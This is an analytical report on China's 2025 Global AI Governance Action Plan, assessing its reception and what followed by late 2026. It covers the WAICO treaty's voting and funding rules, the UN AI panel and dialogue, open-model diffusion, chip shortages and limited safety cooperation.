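Liang, the Tsinghua professor, makes the supporters' case most fully in his column for Xinhua. He argues that the world agrees on the need to govern AI but that the rules are weak and unevenly applied, and that the Action Plan turns shared values into shared actions. In his view, governance should help countries with different needs to develop and not become a tool of rivalry. He contrasts this with the American document's language about preventing adversaries from "free-riding on our innovation and investment".

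That contrast is fair as a description of the two texts. Liang's other evidence is weaker because it relies on word counts, and a government can use the word "global" often without consulting anyone else. He reports that the plan uses "global" 20 times and "international" 16 times, and uses words for cooperation and sharing even more often.

Liang also claims that the plan reflects "broad international consensus". In *A new paradigm*, an opinion article on China Daily's website, Liu (2025) similarly describes the plan as "jointly initiated by China and global partners". Simon (2025), in the same newspaper, cites China's invitation of more than 40 countries and international organisations to Shanghai as an example of multilateral leadership.

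The plan has no signatories. Its preamble begins "we hereby put forward", in the version from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, without explaining who "we" are. At the Security Council, Ma listed the plan among things China had done. Chinese leaders also spoke of consensus as still to be reached. Li called for it on the day of the release, and in September Ma urged countries to build it, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*.

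The claim of consensus is sound for most of point 11, because the UN Panel and the UN Dialogue come from the Global Digital Compact, which has wide agreement. China was one of many supporters of the two bodies, and at the Security Council Panama credited Costa Rica and Spain with leading the negotiations to set them up. The claim is unsupported for much of the rest of the plan, including the proposals on computing standards, open-source compliance and mutual recognition of safety assessments, which have no comparable agreement behind them.

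### Safety, influence and markets

Concordia AI described the plan's safety proposals as detailed, although the text gives most of them only a phrase each. It saw strong support for international measures such as joint testing and emergency protocols, and thought the plan reflected a growing view that safety belongs in capacity building and open-source development. But it doubted the plan's practical effect, because the plan came from WAIC rather than directly from the central government, and no government body had publicly taken charge of carrying it out. These doubts are more telling than its praise, because Concordia AI hosted a safety forum at the conference.

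Others also found the safety language encouraging. MIRI, an American research institute that warns that AI could cause human extinction, lists the plan's call for a "widely recognized" safety framework in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Such a call stood out more in 2025 than it would have two years earlier. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, points out that the word "safety" did not appear in that year's G7 statement on AI, and that Britain had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

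In December, an editorial in the journal Nature, *China is leading the world on AI governance* (2025), urged governments to "get on board" with WAICO. It argued that such a body would be in all countries' interests and contrasted China's proposal with the lack of national AI regulation in the United States. The editorial endorsed the organisation but not the plan's thirteen points. A more cautious Nature news article, *China wants to lead the world on AI regulation*, noted that a binding agreement faced many hurdles.

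The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and politics, published a rebuttal in which its researcher Alex Colville reported that a simple, long-known trick could get leading Chinese chatbots to give dangerous instructions, but that OpenAI had blocked it. He also quoted a prediction, from an expert commentary issued with a Chinese safety framework, that the framework would win international trust and help Chinese AI "to expand globally". He concluded that China would put itself first when safety and national development conflicted.

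The tests are good evidence that strict regulation had not made those products safe. They are weaker evidence against an international body, which could give Chinese companies a reason to improve. A commercial motive doesn't rule out sincere concern about safety, because exporters need customers to trust their products. Colville makes a stronger point about open models, which are central to China's strategy and hard to protect from misuse once released. The Action Plan promotes both open source and safety but does not explain which should take priority when they conflict.

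*From innovation to deployment*, an article in Internet Policy Review, found the plan's promise of inclusion "state-centric" and lacking in operational substance. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama (2025), in *China’s AI Governance Ambitions and Their Implications for Free Expression*, warned that China was exporting its model of AI governance and that democracies risked letting others define the future of speech. Supporters answer that the plan respects each country's right to choose its own rules. This addresses the charge that China is imposing its model, but not the worry about speech, since a government that censors its citizens would also be free to choose its own rules.

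The consultancy Sinolytics saw a contest for markets as well as influence. Tao's *South-South cooperation* (2025) described China as presenting itself as a partner to developing countries while the United States pursued a "race to win". The United States also sought markets, and said so more openly. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* describes a US executive order of July 2025 that sought worldwide adoption of American technology, standards and governance models.

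In May 2026 Basu compared China's bid for influence with how the United States had once shaped internet governance to suit its values and companies. Basu also accepted that China's training and infrastructure offered real opportunities to the countries receiving them. Basu thought those countries were unlikely to adopt Beijing's views along with its technology, because a decade of Chinese and Russian diplomacy on cyberspace had not produced wholesale agreement with their vision of state control.

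## What has been carried out, September 2025 to December 2026

The most visible result of China's AI diplomacy since July 2025 is WAICO, an organisation that the Action Plan does not mention. The plan set no deadlines or targets, so the only way to measure it is to check what happened to each of its main proposals. Some of these results might have happened without the plan, because China was already training foreign officials and publishing open models before July 2025.

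### WAICO becomes a treaty

WAICO had a name, a purpose and a likely host city when Li Qiang proposed it. Xi Jinping took up the proposal on 1 November 2025 at the South Korea summit of APEC, the forum of Pacific Rim economies. Concordia AI noted afterwards in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, that details were still sparse. Chinese officials were still preparing for the launch in June 2026, according to *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026), a notice from Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance.

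Foreign Minister Wang Yi and representatives of 28 other countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, the day before that year's WAIC opened. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, according to the Fudan centre's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026): Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. Xinhua reported that by 9 November the foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, counted 38 founding members, though he did not name the 38th.

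For most of these countries, "founding member" means only that the government has signed the agreement and intends to join. The agreement takes effect once three countries have ratified it. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). On 18 November Russia published its government's decision to accept the agreement, the Russian news agency Sputnik reported. In November Guo described WAICO as still being set up, and there was no news of a third ratification by early December.

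The Action Plan probably did little to bring about the founding of WAICO, because Li had called for an international mechanism open to all countries a year before the plan appeared. But the founders adopted much of the plan's content.

### Aims, votes and money

Article 2 of the agreement gives WAICO four aims: to make human-centred AI available to everyone, to widen cooperation in an open and non-discriminatory environment, to narrow the AI divide, and to address the risks of AI together. Article 3 limits the organisation to civilian uses (Magliveras, 2026).

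Article 3 also lists WAICO's tasks, most of which resemble those in the Action Plan. WAICO would match suppliers of AI with customers, promote capacity building, coordinate national rules and technical standards, support open-source development, and work with the UN and other organisations. The list does not include testing AI systems or responding to incidents, two of the plan's main safety proposals.

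WAICO has two organs, a Council in which member states make decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. The Council meets in plenary every year and elects its own chair. It can create working groups and admit observers, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*.

Two-thirds of the Council's members make a quorum. The Council must first try to reach consensus, and if that fails it can decide by two-thirds of the members present and voting. No country has a veto in such a vote, so the others could in principle outvote China. With 38 members, 26 would be a quorum, and if all 26 voted, 18 could carry a decision. With only three members, two would be a quorum, and if only those two voted, both would have to agree. Magliveras worries that in this early period an organisation meant for the whole world could amount to an arrangement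 between two governments.

Members will pay annual contributions based on the classes that the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for postal services, uses for its budget. The Council can also consider how developed a country is and what it can afford. WAICO may also earn money from projects and accept contributions from governments, international organisations, companies and individuals. The Council must approve these contributions, and they must not distort WAICO's aims. These conditions matter because a company that sells AI could help fund the body that introduces it to customers. The agreement leaves the details to financial regulations that the Council has yet to adopt.

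### Who joined and who stayed away

SESEC lists the first 37 signatories: 16 in Asia (where it counts Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe (Belarus, Serbia and Georgia). None belongs to the G7 or the EU. SESEC also cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 have nearly half the world's population, but more than a third of those people live in China.

India is the most important developing country that has not signed the WAICO agreement. It also seems not to have joined a declaration on AI by the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a security and economic group led by China and Russia. The text in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* lists nine of the group's ten member states as its authors, omitting only India. All nine have signed the WAICO agreement.

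Some countries have joined WAICO while also working with Washington. Kazakhstan, whose president praised China's leadership at WAIC, had joined Pax Silica three weeks earlier. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings Institution briefing (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), describes Pax Silica as an American-led group that aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals. Brazil and Kenya attended the G7 summit in June as partner countries and signed the WAICO agreement in July. The two camps that CNBC's expert saw forming in 2025 therefore overlap.

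Guterres came close to endorsing WAICO. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that he called it a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative and said that governing AI could not be left to a handful of countries or companies. He was speaking for himself, since the General Assembly has not endorsed WAICO.

European critics were more worried about the practices the organisation might normalise. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of comments from a Bratislava think tank, Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 argues that WAICO could have influence without replacing existing bodies. It could train officials and set standards, and its members could then promote China's state-centred approach elsewhere. Caster calls Serbia's membership a wake-up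 call for Europe.

In the same collection, Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, doubts that WAICO is mainly a rule-making body. On the evidence so far, Blablová thinks it brings together work that China was already doing with individual countries, and expects Chinese norms to spread with models and infrastructure rather than through documents. This view fits the treaty's list of functions better than Caster's does, although the two are compatible. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of expert comments from Stanford University, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China considers the offer attractive to countries that cannot afford the best American models. But Schaefer notes that China's earlier attempts to found technology organisations had little success, and wants to see a broader range of countries sign.

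### Measuring WAICO against other institutions

A month before the signing, *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) compared the planned organisation with 14 other AI governance institutions and texts. Four of the five researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and the fifth works in Rio de Janeiro. They declare no competing interests.

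They read each institution's founding statement and scored how much it emphasised various principles, giving each 0, 0.5 or 1. They then combined five of the scores:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

Scores can range from −2 to +3. WAICO scored +2.0, the same as a statement by the BRICS countries, while the EU's AI Act scored −2.0. The UN Panel and the UN Dialogue, which the researchers treated as one case, scored 0. Guey and colleagues conclude that no existing institution offers membership to every state without a test of political values and also centres its agenda on development.

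The index has three positive terms and two negative ones, so an institution that gave full weight to all five principles would score +1 and appear to lean towards sovereignty and development. The gap that WAICO is supposed to fill depends on where the researchers set the boundary between the centre and the corner. UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics is open to all states and scores +1.0, only half a point below the 2023 Initiative, but they place UNESCO near the centre and the 2023 Initiative in the otherwise empty corner. They acknowledge that they have not formally tested whether other people would give the same scores.

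A second scale measures formalization, meaning how much of an institution's machinery exists. An institution earns a point for each of five features: a published charter, a budget, a secretariat, rules for voting and a defined membership. WAICO got 1 out of 5 in June. The treaty changes this considerably:

| Criterion | In the treaty | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public charter | Yes | Two of the three ratifications needed |
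| Secretariat | Yes | Still being set up |
| Budget | Rules on contributions, no amounts | Financial regulations still to come |
| Voting rules | Yes | Not yet in use |
| Defined membership | Open to all states, with Council approval | 38 signatories |

On paper, WAICO now scores 4, or 5 if rules about contributions count as a budget. That puts it level with the OECD's AI principles or the EU's AI Act, and above the UN Panel and the UN Dialogue, which scored 3 but have met.

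Guey and colleagues also predicted that WAICO's members would mostly be developing countries, that it would set no political conditions for joining, and that few members would also belong to the Global Partnership on AI, a group of mostly rich democracies. All three predictions have been correct so far. Article 10 opens WAICO to every state, and only three of the 37 listed signatories (Brazil, Senegal and Serbia) also belong to the partnership. The first two predictions were easy to make, since Chinese officials had already presented WAICO as an open organisation for the Global South.

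### The UN Panel and the UN Dialogue

In point 11 of the Action Plan, China called for the UN Panel and the UN Dialogue to start work early, and both did. The General Assembly voted overwhelmingly in February 2026 to approve the panel's 40 members, over strong objections from the United States, according to LexisNexis' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

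The panel's co-chairs, Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Philippine journalist Maria Ressa, presented its first report at the opening session of the UN Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. As Tanner and colleagues describe it, the report warns that software agents are improving faster than reliable ways to control them. It also attributes the AI divide to countries' unequal influence over how AI develops, as well as to unequal access. The co-chairs chose not to recommend policies because they thought recommendations would politicise the panel's evidence.

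The Geneva meeting was open to all 193 UN member states and to companies, researchers and civil society. The United States had opposed the panel but still took part at working level. It sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about adopting AI, economic growth and liberty.

The consultations before the meeting drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first. China's emphasis on capacity building therefore matches governments' first priority.

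The Action Plan had little visible influence on any of this. Governments had agreed to create both bodies in September 2024, ten months before the plan, and both would very likely have met on much the same schedule without it. China's support may have helped when the United States objected, but the vote was not close. The next session will be in New York in May 2027, and the General Assembly has not yet provided for any after that. At a Brookings expert discussion in July, some participants found the Geneva talks abstract, while others saw them as the first real chance for the Global South to shape AI governance.

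### Training and two new action plans

China proposed the "AI+" International Cooperation Initiative on 24 September 2025, two months after the Action Plan, according to *Artificial Intelligence Issues*, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' list of its official positions. "AI+" is the government's term for bringing AI into existing industries and services, and the initiative extends this domestic policy to cooperation with other countries.

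At WAIC in July 2026, Xi promised developing countries more training and seminars, cooperation centres with other regions, and a weather warning system that uses AI, according to Blablová. Basu found developing countries attending seminars in May 2026, but this is weak evidence that the plan itself made a difference, because China had already promised ten workshops in 2024. It is also weak evidence that participants could later build or regulate AI at home.

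Government departments issued two more detailed documents at the same conference. The National Development and Reform Commission (the state planning agency) and other departments issued the AI Development Cooperation Action Plan. It covers eight areas, including data, computing power, open source and digital skills, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). The commission also published ten case studies of Chinese AI projects with other countries. This was the third such collection in three years, so the series began before the July 2025 Action Plan.

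The other document, an action plan on international AI ethics governance, came out under the guidance of the industry ministry. It calls for ethical oversight throughout an AI system's life, risk-based regulation, and help for developing countries, according to CADE's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance*. It also proposes clarifying the responsibilities of AI developers and users, which partly restores the accountability that the Shanghai Declaration included but the July 2025 Action Plan left out.

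In 2025, no government body had publicly taken charge of carrying out the Action Plan, which was one of Concordia AI's doubts about it. Both documents address this doubt. The industry ministry has now said it will work with international organisations to implement the ethics document. But the planning agency's document still "encourages" countries to build open-source communities together, as the Action Plan had proposed a year earlier.

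Yao et al. (2026), of Fudan University in Shanghai, give the most favourable account of delivery in *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*. They argue that AI governance has moved from principles to institutions and projects since the Action Plan, and that China's contribution is becoming an important part of this. Their summary mentions open models, training and digital infrastructure, but gives no figures for money spent, people trained or computing power supplied. They also set a demanding standard for cooperation, which they write should go beyond buying equipment, getting access to platforms and short-term training, and should leave countries able to develop AI independently. Much of what China has offered so far is short-term training.

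### Open models and scarce chips

Chinese technology has spread furthest through open models. Yao et al. report that a Malaysian company, Skyvast Cloud, runs AI services on Chinese chips with models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. A Malaysian laboratory has also adapted models from another Chinese company, Z.ai. Yao et al. call Malaysia the first country in Southeast Asia with a "sovereign full-stack" AI system, which is true only in a narrow sense. Malaysians may control the data and servers, but the chips and original models come from China.

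Countries outside WAICO use these models too. Singapore is not among the 37 listed signatories, but AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, based a version of its language model for Southeast Asia on Alibaba's Qwen in late 2025.

The Action Plan accounts for little of this success. DeepSeek published its best-known model, R1, in January 2025, six months before the plan. Most of these releases are open-weight, meaning that developers publish the trained model but not everything needed to reproduce it. Companies have their own reasons to publish. In the CEIAS collection, the economist Alicia García Herrero describes a strategy of winning users with models that anyone can download and run, although this means companies cannot charge much for them.

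That cost could also end the strategy. García Herrero doubts that companies with such thin profits can keep competing. Schaefer points out that training costs are rising and that more capable models are riskier to release, though Xi reaffirmed China's commitment to open source at WAIC. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, also writing for DigiChina, mentions media reports that Beijing might restrict foreign access to some models. The Action Plan would allow this, since it promises the open flow only of "non-sensitive" technology.

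China has less to offer in computing power, which point 4 called on countries to build quickly. According to the UN Panel's report, the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15 percent. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7 percent of the capacity of the largest American one.

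China is so short of chips that it will find it hard to supply large data centres to 37 partners as well as its own companies. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an Asia Society report by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, acknowledges the shortage but finds that Chinese companies are adapting to it. One adaptation is to use efficient models that run on modest hardware, which also suit poorer countries.

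### Safety cooperation

Point 10 of the Action Plan, on safety, has produced the least cooperation between countries. Point 12 proposed that countries recognise each other's AI safety assessments, but there is no sign that any government has agreed to recognise China's, or that China recognises any other country's.

The closest step to shared testing has been an invitation to organisations worldwide to join an initiative for pooling methods and resources to evaluate AI models. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-affiliated research institute, made the invitation when it launched the initiative at a UN technology summit in Geneva in July 2026, according to Tanner and colleagues. Any results would help prepare for mutual recognition, because governments cannot accept each other's tests until they agree on what to test.

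Within China, attention to extreme risks has grown. In his WAIC speech, Xi referred to "loss of control", the danger that the Action Plan had left out. Arcesati believes this was the first time Xi had mentioned the risk specifically in connection with AI, but is not sure that he meant the same thing by it as Western safety researchers do. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group noticed that Xi also gave prominence to an early warning system. Lu thinks this is because Chinese models are now close to the most advanced ones, so Beijing finds it harder to treat their dangers as distant. Concordia AI reports that TC260 issued a third version of its safety framework in September. These are changes in domestic policy, and nothing connects them to the Action Plan.

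An emergency channel may instead come from direct talks with Washington. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, and Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).
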